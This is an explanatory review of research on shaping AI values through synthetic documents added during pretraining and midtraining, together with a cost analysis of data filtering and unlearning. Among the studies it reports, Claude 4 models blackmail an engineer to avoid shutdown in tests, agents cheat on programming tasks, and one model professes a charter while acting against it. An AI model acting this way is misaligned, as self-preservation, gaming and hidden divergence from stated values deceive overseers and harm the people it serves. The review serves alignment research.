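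This comparison probably understates what post-training can do. The safety examples, which came from the Olmo 3 recipe, mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason the models with positive documents got slightly worse during post-training. They also tested Ai2's 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, which chose the misaligned action on 17% and 15% of the article questions, respectively. Those models trained on far more text, so this second comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer can reach a similar score without adding positive documents.

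Timing mattered less than one might expect. With positive documents added only at the end, the model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time after post-training, close to the 13% from adding them throughout. Developers can make the late addition to an existing base model. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave 24%, which is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that earlier or later is better. The negative documents also had an unexpected effect, in that the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues compare this to the finding that models trained partly on 4chan text were easier to make polite.

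They also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This is some reassurance that benign fine-tuning does not undo earlier training. But the other models held steady too, so it does not show that the effects of early documents last longer than those of ordinary safety training. An early draft had reported that some models moved back towards their old behaviour, but that result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with far more data.

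The positive documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. All four main models became misaligned on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic tests, such as carrying out a long task with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models.

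The researchers made three versions from one pre-trained model. The first was trained on 230,000 positive documents, or about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of negative ones. The third was trained on neither set. Each version then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

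On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version with positive documents chose the aligned action most often, followed by the version with no documents and then the one with negative documents, as expected. All three chose it much more often than in the original experiment, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not hold in seven chat tests. These measured, among other things, whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, whether the model deceived people in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and whether it would blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The positive and negative versions scored about the same on five of the tests. The positive version did better on the blackmail test, and the negative version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test,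 both scored at least as well as the version with no documents.

The three versions of the model also did not rank consistently across the tests of agents. Some of these tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others set programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The versions' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more salient to a model, so that reinforcement learning can correct it with fewer examples. This idea would fit the odd result for negative documents in the earlier experiment, but nobody has tested it directly.

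Several differences could explain why one experiment looks so much more encouraging than the other:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end | Between pre-training and post-training |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when late | 340 million tokens |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, far behind the leading models | Similar to o4-mini |
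| Post-training | Conversations and DPO, with safety examples | Reasoning training, without safety examples |
| Test | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The stage of training and the amount of text are the least likely explanations for the difference between the two studies, since Tice and colleagues got their largest changes in base models from 500 million tokens at the very end. OpenAI does suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the effects of documents added earlier might last better. The choice of test probably matters most. In OpenAI's experiment, the same three versions of the model differed on the two-choice questions but hardly at all on the chat and agent tests. The two studies therefore agree on the type of test they both used, and only OpenAI used the others. Reasoning training may explain some of the remaining difference,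 because the harm from the negative documents tended to fade during it.

### Documents about a model's intended values

Documents about particular dilemmas may teach a model only the answers to those dilemmas. Anthropic has tried a broader approach, using documents about its constitution for Claude, a statement of the values and character it wants the model to have.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the earlier finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown in fictional tests. Nearly all of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in such stories. In support of this, they report that Claude Sonnet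 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

To change those expectations, they trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations. Many narrated a character's reasoning as well as its actions, and some only showed an AI coping with a difficult conversation. Training on a large, carefully made set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories gave reasons for the characters' actions.

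The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues have shown that the documents work well with later training that has the same aim, which is an easier test than later training without that aim.

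Conversations used in post-training also worked well. In one dataset, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and received carefully reasoned replies. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. The starting points differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they are a reason not to assume that documents work better. Documents had a clearer advantage in teaching facts. Models recalled the constitution better after training on documents about it than after training on the same content as questions and answers. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

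Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports less consistent results with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed desirable traits, then generated forum threads, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having them, as well as conversations in which the model displayed them. They evaluated the model on four safety tests that differed from the training data, including one in which the model plays a therapist and a simulated client tries to get it to endorse delusions. Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations.

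Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. Some early models could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that examples of the form "in situation X, show trait Y" can teach a model to show Y all the time. The same thing happened with their training conversations, where a model trained on examples of sensibly asking for clarification also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

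### When later examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding public test, reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI could follow a charter, which shares out the work by fixed rules, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

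When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents therefore determined how it interpreted ambiguous examples, as supporters of the method hope. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

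The documents also had limited success with rules that later training did not demonstrate. Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The improvement shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them. This matters because developers would most want to use such documents for situations that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

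Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a test on Gemma 4, an open relative of Gemini, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting its wording, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

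These results come from an artificial task, mostly with one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. Other research is similarly mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Cho and others (2026) found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents.

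### Whether to filter what people write about AI

The AI Futures Project has responded to the charge that its scenario *AI 2027* might help cause the behaviour it warns about. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which the group wrote before these experiments, argues that pre-training has only a minor influence on a model's values. It notes that current assistants behave much more like the helpful characters their developers trained them to be than like the Terminator. The group expects that reinforcement learning on hard problems will take up a growing share of training and will teach models to pursue success at the expense of other constraints, whatever they have read.

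The main evidence that post-training overrides earlier training is an Anthropic experiment from 2025. Claude cheated more on a task after training on fake documents that described it as often cheating, but simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of this tendency. Tice and colleagues found that differences from pre-training remained after post-training, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. The OpenAI and charter experiments support a milder version, in which later training usually prevails when its aim differs from that of earlier training.

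The AI Futures Project has better support for its claim that one more story makes no practical difference. Tice and colleagues needed thousands of negative documents per situation to move the baseline by six points. If the problem turned out to be serious, the AI Futures Project would want AI companies to clean their training data, since nobody could stop everyone from discussing the subject.

Some people want companies to start now by removing most hostile fiction and safety discussion about AI and generating millions of stories in which AI helps and protects people. The experiments support adding stories more than removing text. When Tice and colleagues combined filtering with positive documents, the rate on the article questions fell to 4% before post-training, compared with 9% for the documents alone. After post-training, the combination did no better, at 16% against 13% for the documents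 alone.

Tice and colleagues do not recommend filtering, because this small benefit does not justify the effort or the loss of useful text. When discussing an early draft, they added that a model trained without this text would understand AI risks poorly and so be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers. Another participant pointed out that such a model might still discover cheating during reinforcement learning, without having read why people object to it. Tice and colleagues do see a case for removing certain technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model avoid detection. Removing such details would be closer to filtering hazardous knowledge than to shaping a disposition.

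*alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model may recognise the added documents as fabrications and conclude that its developers deceived it because they distrusted it. The model could then adopt a role familiar from fiction, the rebel who discovers that his world is an illusion. The essay presents this as speculation, and critics replied that there is no evidence for it. One added that the documents will have shaped the model before it knows enough about its situation to object. Both sides liked the idea of telling the model that the stories are synthetic and why its developers wrote them.

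## What each choice costs the developer

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs late in training takes very little compute. Filtering a subject out of the whole corpus also takes little if the developer decides to do it before training starts, but a developer who decides afterwards has to train the model again. Counting the arithmetic operations each choice requires gives a rough comparison.

### Counting operations

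A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about $4N$ more operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates that training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Running the finished model over the same text takes about $2ND$.

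Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The number of operations is

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{24}$$

Suppose that a filter uses a classifier with $n$ parameters, which reads every token once. Its cost as a share of training is

$$\frac{2nD}{6ND}=\frac{n}{3N}$$

Running a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters over the pre-training corpus adds 0.19% to the training compute of a 70-billion-parameter model and 1.9% to that of a 7-billion-parameter model. These percentages depend only on the sizes of the two models, not on the size of the corpus. For midtraining, the added share is the number of midtraining tokens divided by the number of pre-training tokens, so a stage of 100 billion tokens adds 0.67% to a run of about 15 trillion.

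Ettinger and colleagues recorded that the main stage of pre-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 977,000 H100-hours for 5.5 trillion tokens, including time lost to crashes. At the same number of operations per hour, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 5.8 million H100-hours, or about $12 million at $2 an hour.

| Choice | Operations | Share of the original run | Approximate cost |
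|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier over every token | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | 0.19% | $22,000 |
| Midtraining on 100 billion tokens | $4.2\times10^{22}$ | 0.67% | $78,000 |
| Unlearning with 1.6 million tokens | $6.7\times10^{17}$ | 0.00001% | $1 |
| Unlearning, then distillation (UNDO) | $3.8$–$5.0\times10^{24}$ | 60–80% | $7–9 million |
| Second full run | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 100% | $12 million |

The unlearning figure assumes one pass over the largest amount of text given to any method in Che and colleagues' tests. A developer would make more than one pass and try several settings, so the actual cost would be higher. But even a run on 0.01% of the pre-training data would cost only about $1,200, and the standard methods needed less data than that in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

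Measures against memorisation change the training run itself. If the goldfish loss skips every fourth token, the model must be trained on a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens, which would add about $4 million here. Skipping 2%, as the Apertus developers did, would add about $240,000. Differential privacy has a much larger drawback because it makes the model less capable. VaultGemma is about five years behind models trained without it.

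### Costs that the count leaves out

The formula gives a lower limit. O'Brien and colleagues measured about $8.3ND$ in their runs, mainly because they saved memory by recalculating activations instead of storing them. Processors also work less efficiently in some stages than in others. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that took about 250,000 processor-hours to train, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Its midtraining needed 2% as many operations as pre-training but 5% as many hours, because the processors ran at 8% of their peak speed instead of 21%.

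Building a filter can take more computation than running it. In the most compute-intensive filter for which O'Brien and colleagues calculated a total, language models used about two-thirds of the operations to write and label examples for the classifier. This work does not grow with the corpus, so it matters less for larger training runs.

Expert knowledge costs more than running the classifier. The WMDP papers and questions, on which that filter relied, cost over $200,000 to produce. At that price, expert data for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost nine times as much as running the classifier. The compute contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pre-training runs came to $476,000. Engineers' time is harder to estimate. It matters most for designs such as GRAM, which save a developer from training a separate model for each set of abilities but complicate the whole training system.

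The compute ratio can also be used to put a price on lost general ability. In the 800-million-parameter experiment of Roland and colleagues, filtered models had an average ratio of 0.99 on general text, equivalent to losing 1% of their training compute. The same loss in the 70-billion-parameter model would be worth about $120,000, over five times the cost of running the classifier. Adding text can also reduce general ability. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues lowered the average score on seven general tests by up to four percentage points.

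### Testing an intervention on small models

Before spending $12 million, a developer can train small pilot models with and without the change and see how the difference between them varies with size. Suppose the pilots have 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training both versions at every size would take $2.0\times10^{22}$ operations, or 0.32% of the full run. The developer then fits a curve such as $aC^{-\alpha}$ to each version's losses, where $C$ is training compute, and extends both curves to the full run's compute.

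The full run uses 820 times as much compute as the largest pilot, so a small error in the fitted exponent becomes a large error in the forecast. If the compute slowdown on the forget domain grows as $C^{0.5}$, it will be 29 times as large in the full model as in the largest pilot, but with an exponent of 0.4 it will be only 15 times as large.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from pilot runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But it adds that pilot runs alone cannot show whether a result will hold at a larger scale, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

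A pilot can mislead when its models score no better than chance, because effective and ineffective filters then look the same. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute score above chance. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak to show any effect of filtering on exam questions, so they used loss at those sizes. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can improve steadily while the model still chooses the wrong option.

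The training settings used in pilot runs can also distort a comparison. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data. The datasets ranked very differently when used to train 125-million-parameter models at a customary learning rate than when used to train 1-billion-parameter models with settings tuned for each dataset. In one case, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of a web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

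Their explanation considers a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. The loss on the test text changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{train}}$$

where the $g$s are the gradients on the two texts and $H$ describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term reflects how well the training text teaches what the test measures. The second depends on the curvature, and at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first. Training the pilots at a much lower learning rate shrinks the second term. This raised the correlation between the small and large models' rankings to above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. The experiments went no further than 1 billion parameters and did not cover hazardous knowledge.

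Some effects barely appear in small models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model add short comments to about a tenth of the pre-training documents. In each comment, an AI reflects on the text in the first person, guided by a written constitution. Some models saw the comments from the start, others only in midtraining. The researchers tested both kinds on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. Starting early lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

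The smaller experiment used about a ninth of the compute, and a developer who ran only that one might have chosen midtraining and missed most of the benefit. But midtraining did at least as well at both scales in making the model resist prompts designed to get around refusals. Minder and colleagues compared only two scales, so the trend is only suggestive.

Pilot results can also be too optimistic. Tice and colleagues found a clear effect, but it did not carry over to realistic tests when OpenAI put a stronger model through reasoning training. A pilot that stops before post-training leaves out a stage that can undo the effect.

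A single pilot model takes little compute, but developers often need many. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine sources of training data, one pilot with 100 million parameters took 1.7 processor-hours, and a target model with 1 billion parameters took 233. One set of 1,024 pilots took about 1,800 hours, nearly eight times as many as the target model. The whole project used about 51,000 processor-hours, of which 34,000 went to the reported experiments and the rest to preliminary work and failed jobs.

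### Why midtraining is easier to try

A developer has to choose a corpus-wide filter before the longest stage of training begins. A developer who finds a fault 40% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter run has already spent $4.7 million, and must either start again or accept the much weaker effect of filtering that begins late.

A mistake in midtraining wastes much less time and compute than one in pre-training, because the developer can return to the saved base model and try a different mix of data. Ai2 did two midtraining runs in parallel for its 32-billion-parameter model, merged the results and evaluated them, all in about a day and a half. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, while repeating only the 50 billion tokens of midtraining would take about 1,800 at the same rate. OpenAI chose midtraining for its own test partly because such changes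 are "easier to derisk" and so companies are more likely to adopt them.

Changing midtraining in a finished product takes more than the 0.67% in the example, because the developer also has to repeat post-training on the new base model. For Olmo 3, post-training took nine days, although some of that time went on finding good settings that a second attempt could reuse. Midtraining is also better suited to adding material than to removing it, since leaving a subject out at this stage does not erase what the model learned about it earlier.

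### Quality filters when compute is plentiful

Any filter discards text the model might have learned from. Developers routinely discard most of the web as low-quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens and the strictest kept 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often with several passes over the text.

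Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was limited, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss when trained on it than on any filtered version. Large models even benefited from training on web pages whose words had been shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can process bad text in components that do not interfere with what it learns from good text.

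The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the corpus. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the output of one of the stricter filters after about one pass through a corpus of 670 million tokens, three passes through one of 2 billion, and ten through one of 10 billion. Extending the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of a large Common Crawl collection, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations. This is 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs and 160,000 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model. The estimate is also based on samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. A developer with an ordinary budget should still filter for quality.

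The study does not settle whether to filter for safety. It measures general loss and performance on easy general tests, where learning more is always better, whereas a safety filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to keep helping against text that teaches wrong answers, such as pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France, but a paper on making a virus more infectious is dangerous because it is accurate. If large models can learn from shuffled pages, they may also learn more from the few hazardous documents a filter misses, which would be a reason to filter more strictly.

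The result matters for safety filtering because, when text is scarcer than compute, each harmless page that a filter removes by mistake is a greater loss. But O'Brien and colleagues' safety filters removed less than 10% of documents, far fewer than the quality filters did.

### A hazard found after training

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model discovers after release that it gives useful help with making a toxin that the filter didn't cover.

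If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can block questions and answers about the toxin the same day. It can then apply unlearning, though this probably leaves the knowledge in the weights. The computation for unlearning costs almost nothing. Most of the work is in having experts decide which knowledge to remove and testing whether it remains.

How the developer can remove the knowledge more thoroughly depends on where it came from. If the relevant documents entered only in midtraining, the developer can leave them out and repeat midtraining and post-training. If they were in the pre-training corpus, the developer can pay either $12 million for a new run or $7–9 million for UNDO, which nobody has tested on a model this large. A modular design would help only if the toxin fell within a subject that the developer had separated in advance, and methods for deleting individual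 documents have a similar limitation. For a closed model, it is usually sensible to keep the patch and add the toxin to the filter for the next model.

Filtering for the toxin from the start would have cost about $340,000 in this example: $22,000 for the classifier, $200,000 for expert data and $120,000 in lost ability. On money alone, filtering for a foreseeable hazard is worth that much if it has more than about a 3% chance of avoiding a second run.

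If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask download sites to withdraw the old one, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, states that there is no way to "implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A replacement corrected by unlearning protects only against people who switch to it. Even a new model trained on filtered data would leave the original in circulation. An attacker could also spend about $230 on computing to fine-tune the new model on 300 million tokens of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to look for hazards before release, including by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.
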